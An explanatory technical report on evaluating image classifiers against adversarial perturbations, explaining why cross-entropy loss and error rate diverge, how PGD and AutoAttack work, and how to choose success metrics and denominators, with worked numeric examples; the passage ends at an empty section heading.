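# Loss and error rate in adversarial attacks: why they diverge and how to choose an attack objective

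## What an adversarial evaluation measures

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input is usually an image. Changing a few thousand pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice can make a classifier output "dog" for an image it had correctly classified as "cat". An adversarial evaluation measures how vulnerable a model is to such changes. The evaluator searches around each test input for a change that causes a mistake, then reports the number of inputs on which the attack failed.

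Random testing is a poor substitute for this search because it can easily miss rare failures that a deliberate search can target directly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

But the search needs a quantity to guide it that can increase gradually, usually a smooth loss, while the published result is a count of mistakes. The two are easy to confuse, so it helps to compute both for a single image.

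### One image through a classifier

Suppose a classifier with three classes (cat, dog, truck) is given a picture of a cat. The last layer of the network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. If the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck, the classifier correctly predicts cat.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the probabilities are 70.5% for cat, 25.9% for dog and 3.5% for truck. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the prediction stays the same.

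The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class, here −ln 0.705, or 0.35. It would be zero if the model gave "cat" a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, and it is positive whenever the prediction is right. The error is just 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average over a test set is the error rate.

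Now let an attacker try two small alterations of the picture.

| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy | Margin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 0.705 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0 |
| First alteration | 1.4, 1.3, −0.8 | 0.496 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second alteration | 1.3, 1.4, −0.8 | 0.449 | 0.80 | −0.1 | 1 |

The first alteration doubles the loss and wins the attacker nothing. The second adds only another 0.10 and succeeds.

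### Which changes are allowed

An attacker with no limits could simply replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so an evaluation starts from a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to make the model predict any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong class (a targeted attack). The strictest tests give the attacker the whole model, including its parameters. This report assumes such "white-box" access.

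An attacker's capability is the set of inputs the attacker is allowed to use. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines this set as every valid input within a distance epsilon, the perturbation budget, of the original. For images, the distance is most often the largest change to any single pixel value, called the L-infinity norm.

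A common attack budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers commonly receive those numbers divided by 255. The budget therefore lets the attacker change every value at once by up to eight levels in either direction. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, but a value of 3 can go down only to 0, because the result must still be an image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes with 3,072 values per image.

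The limit on how much an attacker may change an input is a narrow convention. For example, someone who disguises malware can rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues grant that such limits match real threats imperfectly, but defend them because the definition is precise enough to work with and a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

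### Why the search uses a stand-in

The attacker's actual goal is to find an allowed change that gives a wrong class the highest logit. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, write this as maximising, over all allowed changes, a function that equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Trying every candidate is infeasible because, with 17 possible levels for each of 3,072 values, the number of candidate images has about 3,780 digits.

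Most attacks therefore follow a gradient, which lists how fast the objective changes as each pixel value changes. The gradient of the 0-or-1 error can't guide a search from the original picture because it is zero there. Changing one pixel of the cat picture slightly might lower the "cat" logit from 2.0 to 1.999, but "cat" still has the highest score, so the error is still 0. The gradient stays zero up to the boundary between cat and dog, where the error jumps to 1 and the gradient is undefined, and it is zero again beyond the boundary.

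The attacker therefore optimises a surrogate loss, a smooth function that takes the place of the error. Cross-entropy is one such loss, and it responds to even small changes in the input. Croce and Hein write its gradient as a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The true class has weight p − 1, where p is its probability, and every other class has its own probability as its weight. For the original cat picture, the weights are −0.295 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for truck. A step uphill thus tends to cause a mistake by pushing the cat logit down and the dog logit up, while the truck logit has little influence because its weight is small.

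The drawback is that the attack objective, the quantity the search is designed to raise, is now the loss, while the success metric, the quantity the evaluation reports, is still the number of errors. Robey and colleagues show that even the input with the highest loss in the allowed set does not necessarily cause an error.

### Projected gradient descent

The most commonly used of these searches is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, it performs gradient ascent when used in an attack. For one image, it runs as follows.

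1. Start from a random point in the allowed set around the original image.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, with the model's parameters held fixed.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step: up where the slope is positive, down where it is negative.
5. Project: bring any value that has left the allowed set back to the nearest allowed value. Return to step 2.

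The next image is Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x))), where x is the current image, α is the step size, L is the loss and Π is the projection. The update uses only the sign of each slope because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so changing every value by the full step gives the largest increase in loss predicted from the slopes.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained their CIFAR-10 model using seven steps of size 2 and an epsilon of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A pixel value that is 100 in the original and 105 after the random start rises to 107 if the slope is positive. A second positive slope would raise it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the value drops to 106.

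After the last step, the evaluator gives the final image to the model and scores only the prediction, not the loss that guided the search. If the prediction is still correct, the evaluator can restart from another random point, and one success is enough to count the image as an error.

PGD grew out of a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step of the full size epsilon. That was often enough against undefended networks, one of which misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues, who took many small steps and clipped the result. Mądry and colleagues started such a search from random points, and PGD on cross-entropy became the standard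 attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) now names AutoAttack as the standard. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes (APGD) and different losses, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that uses no gradients.

### A failed search proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. An attack instead measures the share of inputs for which it found no change that causes a mistake. A successful attack is conclusive because the evaluator has the altered image and can show the mistake, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would have worked. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues put it.

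The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues shows how loose the bound can be. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network and the epsilon were the same throughout, so stopping at the one-step attack would have overstated the model's robustness by at least ten points. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and got a lower figure than the original papers for all but one, with a drop of more than ten points for 13 of them.

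If an attack has the wrong objective, running it for more steps will not fix the problem. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that gives every real class a dummy twin. Training teaches the model to assign attacked images to the twin, and the system then converts "dummy cat" to "cat". An ordinary attack lowers the cat logit until some other logit overtakes it. That other logit tends to be the dummy cat, so the final answer is still right. AutoAttack put the robust accuracy at 58.61%, which was a valid upper bound but not a useful one, because the figure fell to 29.52% when Yu and colleagues changed the objective to push down the true class and its twin together.

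A high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and a reader cannot tell which from the number alone. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that AutoAttack cannot separate the two. The name of an attack also guarantees little about its strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of all the attacks tried. On CIFAR-10, APGD from one software library scored 90.9% and APGD from another scored 26%. The paper traces such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

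A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change to an image can alter the prediction. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists one CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 points. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and such proofs often work only for networks designed with the proof in mind. Most entries on the leaderboard have only an upper bound, which later attacks can lower. One entry had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack until evaluators added adversarial images they had made on a related model. Its best known figure is now 64.20%.

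Robust accuracy is an average, so even an exact value gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, a 2026 paper on finding a model's weakest cases, makes this point using the example of 90% robust accuracy at an epsilon of 4/255.

### Three meanings of "budget"

Attack papers use the word "budget" for three quantities that behave quite differently.

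The perturbation budget, epsilon, limits how much the attacker can change each input. Each image has its own budget, so changing one image doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others.

A shared budget is one allowance that the attacker must divide among many predictions. This is normal in attacks on graphs, such as those in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026), where the model labels the nodes of a network and the attacker tampers with the network's structure. Suppose the attacker may alter 50 links among 1,000 accounts. Altering a link to attack an account that the model classifies with great confidence probably flips no prediction, and it leaves one fewer change for accounts that were close to flipping. If each account had its own budget, the failed attempt would waste only computing time.

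Search effort is the computation used to look for an adversarial example. It depends on the number of steps, restarts, target classes and samples. Croce and Hein use "budget" for the number of iterations. Scionis and colleagues use the term "query budget" and count every forward and backward pass through the model. By that count, AutoAttack uses up to 7,566 queries.

A larger epsilon changes the quantity being measured. Croce and Hein tested one classifier with a random component and measured 47.97% robust accuracy at an epsilon of 4/255 but 9.92% at 8/255. More search effort at a fixed epsilon can only bring the estimate closer to the true value, as it did when twenty steps of PGD replaced seven. The returns diminish, however. Croce and Hein found that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations, and they warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of steps.

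## Why the loss can rise while the errors do not

More search effort helps only if the altered inputs with the highest loss are also the ones the model gets wrong. With cross-entropy and three or more classes, this condition can fail on a single input, even if the search is perfect. Averaging the loss over a data set causes a separate problem, even with two classes.

### Between ln 2 and ln K

The cross-entropy of an input depends only on p, the probability that the model gives to the true class. The prediction is wrong if any other class has a higher probability than p, so it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If p is high or low enough, though, p alone determines whether the prediction is correct.

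If the prediction is wrong (counting a tie as an error), some other class has a probability at least as high as p, the probability of the correct class. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so p is at most 1/2, and the loss, −ln p, is at least ln 2, or about 0.693.

If the prediction is right and there are K classes, the true class has the highest of K probabilities that add up to 1. Their average is 1/K, so unless they are all tied, the true class's probability p is more than 1/K and the loss is less than ln K. That limit is 2.303 for ten classes and 6.908 for 1,000.

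Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, derive both bounds and show that neither can be improved. A model can be right with a loss just under ln K if it spreads probability almost evenly over all K classes but gives the true class slightly more than each of the others. It can also be wrong with a loss barely above ln 2, which happens when it splits nearly all the probability between the true class and one rival and slightly favors the rival.

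A loss below 0.693 therefore guarantees a correct prediction, and a loss of ln K or more guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the prediction can be either correct or wrong. The classifier still got the first altered cat picture right, although its loss of 0.70 (p = 0.496) was already in this range. With ten classes the range is much wider, as these two outputs show.

| Output for a ten-class problem | True class | Strongest rival | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
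|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder spread evenly over nine classes | 0.12 | 0.098 | 2.12 | right |
| Remainder all on one rival | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker maximizing the loss would choose the first output, which has about three times the loss of the second but causes no error.

Robey and colleagues give a general version. In their first output, the true class has probability 1/K + d, one rival has 1/K − d, and every other class has 1/K, where d is a small positive number. In the second, the true class has 1/2 − d and a single rival has 1/2 + d. The first prediction is correct and the second is wrong, but the first has the higher loss whenever 1/K + d is less than 1/2 − d. With three classes, this holds when d is below about 0.083. With ten, it holds for every d that keeps the probabilities valid. As the number of classes grows and d shrinks, the loss of the correct prediction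 increases without limit, while the loss of the wrong one stays close to 0.693.

The problem does not arise with two classes, because ln K equals ln 2 and the two bounds are equal. If the true class has less than half the probability, the other class has more than half, so the prediction is wrong when the loss is above 0.693 and correct when it is below.

Le and colleagues compared one trained CIFAR-10 network with eight others. For each pair, they found an unaltered test image that one network misclassified with a lower cross-entropy than the other had when it classified the image correctly. They picked the images for this purpose, so the result shows that such images exist in an ordinary test set but not how common they are.

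### A perfect search that misses the error

An attacker can choose between two outputs only if perturbations within the budget can produce both. Robey and colleagues therefore also work through a complete example that specifies a classifier, an input and a budget.

The input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂. A linear classifier gives three logits: −x₂ for class 1, −x₁ for class 2 and x₁ for class 3. The original input is (0, −1), which the classifier correctly assigns to class 1 with logits of 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move the input a straight-line distance of up to 0.8 in any direction.

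| Change | New point | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.576 | 0.551 | class 1 (right) |
| (0, 0.8) | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.379 | 0.970 | class 1 (right) |
| (0.566, 0.566) | (0.566, −0.434) | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 | 0.399 | 0.920 | class 3 (wrong) |

The change (0, 0.8) gives the highest loss in the allowed set but fails, while the diagonal change succeeds with a lower loss.

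The loss is ln(1 + R), where R is the sum of the exponentials of the rivals' logits divided by the exponential of the true class's logit. Moving straight up lowers the true class's logit as far as possible, to 0.2, and leaves both rivals at 0, so R is 2/1.221, or 1.64. Moving diagonally raises class 3 but lowers class 2 by the same amount, so the rivals' sum rises only to 2.33. The sideways part of the move also uses up distance, which leaves the true class's logit at 0.434. R is then 2.33/1.544, or 1.51, so the loss is lower than after the straight move. Cross-entropy counts both rivals, but the prediction depends only on whether the stronger one exceeds the true class, and after the diagonal move it does, with a logit of 0.566.

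Robey and colleagues read the maximum off a plot, and a short calculation confirms it. An attacker who moves sideways by s can move up by at most √(0.64 − s²). The loss increases with ln(eˢ + e⁻ˢ) + √(0.64 − s²), whose slope is tanh s − s/√(0.64 − s²). For any positive s, tanh s is less than s, and the fraction is more than s because the square root is less than 1. The slope is therefore negative, so moving right lowers the loss, and by symmetry so does moving left.

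The same reasoning applies to every radius up to 1. The nearest errors are 1/√2, or about 0.707, away, so a successful change exists for any radius between 0.707 and 1, but maximising the cross-entropy misses it, however many steps or restarts are used. Beyond a radius of 1, moving straight up makes the true class's logit negative while the rival classes' logits stay at 0, so the attack works.

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), give a simple example in which the input is itself the list of logits. The logits are 3, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. The attacker may change each number by less than 0.51 and may move the input a total distance of 0.7078. Changing the numbers by −0.501, 0.5 and 0 produces 2.499, 2.5 and 1, which makes the prediction narrowly wrong, with a loss of 0.800. The change that maximizes the loss produces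 about 2.49, 2.48 and 1.12. Its loss is 0.806, but the prediction is still right because part of the allowed change went to raising the third class, which was too far behind to win.

Mianjy and Arora tried every change on a grid with 800 values per coordinate, ranked them by loss, and counted how many of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 caused an error. Far fewer of the top changes caused an error when ranked by cross-entropy than when ranked by a "reflected" loss, which rewards the attacker for raising the likelihood of a wrong class.

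Both examples have budgets only slightly larger than the smallest successful change. The second leaves little margin for error, because 0.7078 barely exceeds the 0.7071 needed to produce a tie. An evaluation at a fixed epsilon can include inputs like this, but also many that a much smaller change would flip.

### Why the same loss suits a defender

Cross-entropy is a sensible loss for training because, after rescaling, it is an upper bound on the error. Every wrong prediction has a loss of at least ln 2, so the loss divided by ln 2 is at least 1 whenever the error is 1. When the error is 0, the rescaled loss is still positive. Averaging over a test set gives:

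error rate ≤ mean cross-entropy / ln 2.

A defender tries to make the right-hand side small. If the mean loss is 0.07, at most about 10% of the predictions can be wrong, and reducing the loss to 0.007 lowers that limit to about 1%. If the error rate starts well below the limit, it does not have to fall every time the loss does, but it cannot stay high once the loss is low enough.

An attacker tries to raise the loss, but the loss only sets an upper bound on the error rate, and raising that bound does not necessarily raise the error rate. An attack that increases the mean loss from 0.07 to 0.7 raises the bound from 10% to just over 100%, where it no longer rules out any error rate. With a fixed number of classes K, a cross-entropy loss of ln K or more guarantees an error, but a smaller loss does not. Robey and colleagues therefore overstate the case for a fixed K when they say that the highest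 loss can be arbitrarily large while the error is zero.

An attacker needs a quantity whose increase eventually forces a mistake. The margin, which is the largest rival logit minus the true one, is such a quantity because the prediction is wrong as soon as the margin is positive. Robey and colleagues use it in their Best Targeted Attack, which targets each wrong class separately and keeps the best result.

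Mianjy and Arora make a similar diagnosis for two classes and propose replacing the upper bound on the error with a lower bound. If z is the margin, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and their reflected loss is −ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always below zero and so never exceeds the error. However, both functions increase as z falls, so with two classes the same altered input maximizes both, and any advantage of the reflected loss must come from the search for that input.

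Their experiment fits this explanation. They trained an ordinary network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and attacked it with PGD under a straight-line distance limit. The error was 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. The fast gradient sign method, which uses only the signs of the gradient's components, produced 23.6% with either loss. A likely reason is the size of the gradient. At a margin of 10, the slope with respect to z is about 0.00005 in size for cross-entropy and almost 1 for the reflected loss, so an attack that takes steps in proportion to the gradient hardly moves when it uses cross-entropy.

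The upper bound also helps a defender who trains on attacked inputs. If the highest loss anywhere in an input's allowed set is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the set contains no errors. Robey and colleagues argue that training on loss-maximising changes does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. This holds while the highest loss remains between ln 2 and ln K, where it can fall without removing an error, but not once it falls below ln 2. In practice, however, training relies on a search such as PGD, which may miss the highest loss.

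*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) shows that when a defender uses a convex loss, bringing the worst-case loss down to the lowest value any classifier can reach does not guarantee the lowest worst-case error rate. This applies to the two-class version of cross-entropy, which is convex.

The test uses an input whose two labels are equally likely. For a loss φ and a score a, the expected loss on this input is the average of φ(a) and φ(−a). The guarantee holds only if some score makes that average lower than φ(0). If φ is convex, the average is never lower than φ(0), so every convex loss fails the test. The failure matters where some error is unavoidable. If a classifier can get the worst-case loss arbitrarily close to zero, the upper bound still forces the error rate towards zero.

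### What averaging hides

The mean loss over a data set can be a misleading guide to the error rate, even when there are only two classes and the loss on each input fully determines the prediction. For example, two attacks might start from the same ten inputs. Before either attack, the model gets one wrong, giving the true class a probability of 0.3. It gets two barely right, at 0.55, and seven comfortably right, at 0.9.

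| | Wrong input | Two borderline inputs | Seven other inputs | Mean cross-entropy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Attack on the wrong input | 0.0001 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 10% |
| Attack on the borderline inputs | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 30% |

The first attack raises the mean loss by 0.80 but adds no errors, because the inputs it affects were already misclassified. The second adds two errors but raises the mean loss by only 0.04, so comparing the attacks by mean loss makes the first look twenty times as strong.

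Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single input out of ten can raise the mean loss by any amount, but it can add at most ten percentage points to the error rate. The error rate changes only when an input crosses the decision boundary, and crossing it has no special effect on the loss. An input whose probability for the correct class falls from 0.55 to 0.45 adds 0.20 to the total loss, about as much as one whose probability falls from 0.0001 to 0.00008.

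How much this matters depends on whether the inputs share a perturbation budget. If each image has its own epsilon, the attacker can perturb misclassified and borderline images at the same time, so the attack need not get worse. The problem is then mainly in interpreting the mean loss, for example when someone ranks models by worst-case loss. If the inputs share a budget, the attack itself gets worse, as when a graph attack uses some of its allowed changes on nodes that the model already misclassifies.

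The same imbalance affects ordinary training, without an attacker. *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers* (Le Roux, 2016) compares cross-entropy with the expected error of a classifier that picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities. For each example, that expected error is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. When the true class's logit changes, cross-entropy changes at a rate of 1 − p, and the expected error at a rate of p(1 − p). For an example with p = 0.0001, the first rate is 0.9999 and the second is about 0.0001. Training on cross-entropy therefore gives a lot of weight to examples far on the wrong side of the boundary, at the expense of others that would be easier to correct.

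Le Roux weighted each example's loss by the probability that an earlier version of the model had given its true class, and updated these weights during training. The experiments used linear models on four data sets. On covertype, which has two classes and 581,012 examples, the mean loss rose as soon as the weights changed, but the test error was 32.85% with ten rounds of weighting, compared with 36.32% for ordinary training. On alpha, the mean loss also rose, but the test error stayed at about 21.8%.

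These results show on real data that the mean loss can rise while the error rate falls or stays the same. However, the data were unaltered, and the gains were largest where a linear model was too simple to fit the examples well. With a model that can fit every example, there is less need to fit some at the expense of others.

### When loss and error move together

For most images and most models, raising the cross-entropy does cause errors. The relation between the loss and the margin explains much of this. If m is the margin, then:

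ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) ≤ cross-entropy ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ).

The loss is at the lower limit when one rival class has all the remaining probability, and at the upper limit when all the rivals are tied. At a margin of zero, these limits are ln 2 and ln K, so an example with a loss between them may be classified correctly or incorrectly. If a single rival dominates throughout the attack, the loss stays close to the lower limit and rises almost exactly as the margin falls, as in a two-class problem. The loss can rise without a matching fall in the margin only if at least two rivals have substantial probability, or many weak ones add up.

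A large budget also helps, because once an attack can push the true class's probability below 1/K in a model with K classes, the prediction must be wrong, however the remaining probability is split among the other classes. For a ten-class model, that threshold is 10%.

Measurements on trained networks mostly show modest gaps between attack objectives. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that cross-entropy and the margin perform equally well on most models, with the margin slightly better on some. Gowal and colleagues also compared a carefully tuned PGD attack that used one loss throughout with an attack that targeted each wrong class in turn. The single-loss attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.51%, and the targeted attack reduced it to 44.05%. On a model for handwritten digits,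 the single-loss attack was slightly stronger, with accuracy at 88.21% compared with 88.43% under the targeted attack. They concluded that the number of restarts mattered much more than the choice of loss for that model.

Le and colleagues compared an attack using cross-entropy alone with the full AutoAttack. They attacked one network on each of three image collections, with an epsilon of 8/255 for the first two and 4/255 for ImageNet. The last column shows how much of AutoAttack's reduction in accuracy the cross-entropy attack achieved.

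| Data set | Accuracy without attack | Under APGD with cross-entropy | Under AutoAttack | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 58.39% | 55.54% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 33.55% | 27.68% | 84% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 29.36% | 25.26% | 85% |

The cross-entropy attack finds most of the errors, but the three to six percentage points it misses are enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard. More computation is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because an attack that optimises the margin lowered accuracy to 56.01%, 27.90% and 25.66% on the same three networks and took less time than the cross-entropy attack on each.

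The choice of loss seems to matter even less when the attack only produces training examples. Mianjy and Arora trained two CIFAR-10 networks on 16-step attacks with an epsilon of 8/255, one using ordinary cross-entropy for the attack and the other using the reflected loss. Under the same PGD test, their robust accuracies were 48.92% and 48.79%.

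## Choosing the success metric before the loss

An evaluator should choose the success metric before the loss, because the metric determines which losses are worth trying. The metric can also affect the results more than the loss does. On most trained networks, a better attack loss lowers the measured robust accuracy by a few percentage points, while two reasonable metrics can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

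### Six goals and their metrics

| Attacker's goal | Metric |
|---|---|
| Any wrong answer within a fixed epsilon | Robust accuracy, or the error rate after the attack |
| One particular wrong answer | Share of eligible inputs that end up in the target class |
| A wrong answer with high confidence | Share of inputs on which a wrong class exceeds a stated probability |
| An error from the smallest possible change | Median or mean distance to the nearest error, or accuracy at every epsilon |
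| As many errors as possible from a shared budget | Total errors once the attacker has spent the whole allowance |
| The most misleading probabilities | Mean worst-case loss |

Attacks on image classifiers usually aim to cause any error, which suits cases where all errors are about equally harmful. In malware detection, however, Carlini and colleagues point out that a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The right metric is then the share of malicious programs that get through, since a count of all errors would also include harmless programs that the detector flags by mistake.

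With many classes, a targeted success rate depends on which target the evaluator picks, so it means little without the rule for choosing targets. In the opening example, an attacker has to close a logit gap of 1.0 to get the cat picture classified as a dog, but a gap of 3.0 to get it classified as a truck.

Confidence matters when a system treats uncertain answers differently. Suppose it sends an image to a person whenever the top probability is below 90%. The model gave "dog" only about 50% for the second altered cat picture, so that result counts as an error but would do no harm here. An attack on this system has to keep going after the first error, and a search that stops at the decision boundary would make the system look safer than it is. The evaluator should also report how the safeguard affects results on unaltered data. For defences that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend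 a curve that shows how accuracy on this data changes with the rejection threshold.

The size of the smallest successful change is a natural metric when the application doesn't suggest a particular epsilon. With no limit on the change, any working attack eventually succeeds on every input, so the success rate is uninformative, and Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the distance from the original input instead. Some papers report success at a fixed budget and others report median distance, which Cinà and colleagues list among the reasons results from different papers are hard to compare.

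Neither number can replace the other. The example below lists, for two models, the smallest change (in units of 1/255) that causes an error on each of five inputs.

| Model | Smallest successful changes | Median | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 7/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 60% | 20% |
| B | 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 100% | 0% |

The medians are equal, B is better at the smaller budget, and A is better at the larger one. A curve of robust accuracy against epsilon shows all three results. An attack that searches for the smallest change produces the whole curve in one run, because the evaluator only has to sort the distances. An attack with a fixed budget, such as PGD, needs a separate run for each epsilon or a binary search on each input.

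### When the loss is the right metric

The error rate doesn't measure damage that leaves the top class unchanged. That is fine if a system uses only the predicted class, but many systems use the probabilities. Suppose a payment company multiplies the predicted probability of fraud by the amount at stake to decide which payments to review first. An attacker alters a fraudulent $1,000 payment so that its fraud probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. The model still predicts fraud, so the error is 0, but the cross-entropy rises from 0.05 to 0.60. The expected dollar loss drops from $950 to $550, which moves the payment down the queue.

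For a system like this, the evaluator wants to measure the worst-case loss itself, which Carlini and colleagues give as one common definition of robustness. The attack objective and the success metric are then the same, but the search may still fail to find the highest loss.

However, the loss should match how the model is used. The payment company can lose no more than the payment, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. The company's shortfall is proportional to 1 − p, which rises from 0.05 to 0.45 in the example, so the mean of 1 − p would be a better measure for it than the mean cross-entropy.

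A worst-case loss also needs a reference point, because even the best possible classifier may not get it near zero. If an attacker can turn a certain cat picture and a certain dog picture into the same image, the classifier must give both the same probabilities, so its average cross-entropy over the two is at least ln 2, or 0.693. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends this idea to whole data sets. For a finite sample, it formulates finding the lowest achievable worst-case loss as a convex optimisation problem, for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy. If a model's worst-case loss is already close to that minimum, better training can't reduce it much.

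### The denominator of a success rate

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly before an attack and 450 afterwards, and the attacker does not attack the 100 inputs the model already misclassified.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Error rate after the attack | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |
| Success rate on initially correct inputs | 450 / 900 | 50% |
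| New errors as a share of all inputs | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |

Papers use "attack success rate" for more than one of these. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only initially correct inputs, which gives 50%. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) does the same and gives the formula as 1 minus the ratio of robust accuracy to clean accuracy, here 1 − 0.45/0.90. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a robustness metric, instead defines adversarial accuracy as 1 minus the success rate, so a robust accuracy of 45% would mean a success rate of 55%. The two conventions agree only if the model makes no mistakes before the attack.

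The choice of denominator matters a great deal when comparing models, but hardly at all when comparing attacks on one model, because the attacks share the same denominator. Suppose a second model gets 600 inputs right before the attack and 420 afterwards. Its success rate on initially correct inputs is 30%, against 50% for the first model, yet it gives fewer right answers both with and without an attacker. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers the success rate because robust accuracy depends on clean accuracy as well as on resistance to attack. That is a good reason for measuring how much an attacker can add to a model's existing errors, but someone choosing a model to deploy under attack needs robust accuracy.

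The conversion formula also assumes that no initial error turns into a right answer. An attacker who knows the model can ensure this by leaving misclassified images unchanged. But some errors do become right answers when an evaluator runs a model on a ready-made set of altered images. If 20 of the 450 right answers came from images the model originally got wrong, only 430 of the original 900 survived, and the true success rate is 52%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured this kind of gap after estimating success rates from the drop in accuracy, using a similar clean data set in place of the original. Across 36 models and 19 attacks, the estimates were too low by an average of 3.09 percentage points.

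Carlini and colleagues note that some papers use a still looser rule, counting an attack as successful whenever it changes the model's prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong and the new one is right.

### Several attacks on the same input

An evaluator who runs several attacks can either report the lowest robust accuracy from any single attack or count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Carlini and colleagues recommend the second method, the per-input worst case.

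If one attack breaks 400 of the same 900 initially correct inputs and another breaks 420, the lower of the two robust accuracies is 48%. The per-input figure also depends on how many inputs both attacks break. If the two attacks together break 450 different inputs, it is 45%. It would be 48% with complete overlap and 8% with no overlap, although each attack's separate average is the same in all three cases.

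The per-input figure is closer to the definition of robust accuracy, because a real attacker may use a different method on each input. An additional attack can lower it but never raise it. It also lets two models be compared when each does better against a different attack. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-input result, so a large gap suggests that each attack is missing errors that another can find.

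The same rule applies to other metrics. To measure the smallest successful change, the evaluator keeps the shortest distance found on each input, and to measure worst-case loss, the evaluator keeps the highest loss. But all the attacks must follow the same threat model. Combining an attack that changes every pixel slightly with one that changes a few pixels completely gives a valid result only for an attacker who can make both kinds of change.

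### Ranking models by worst-case loss

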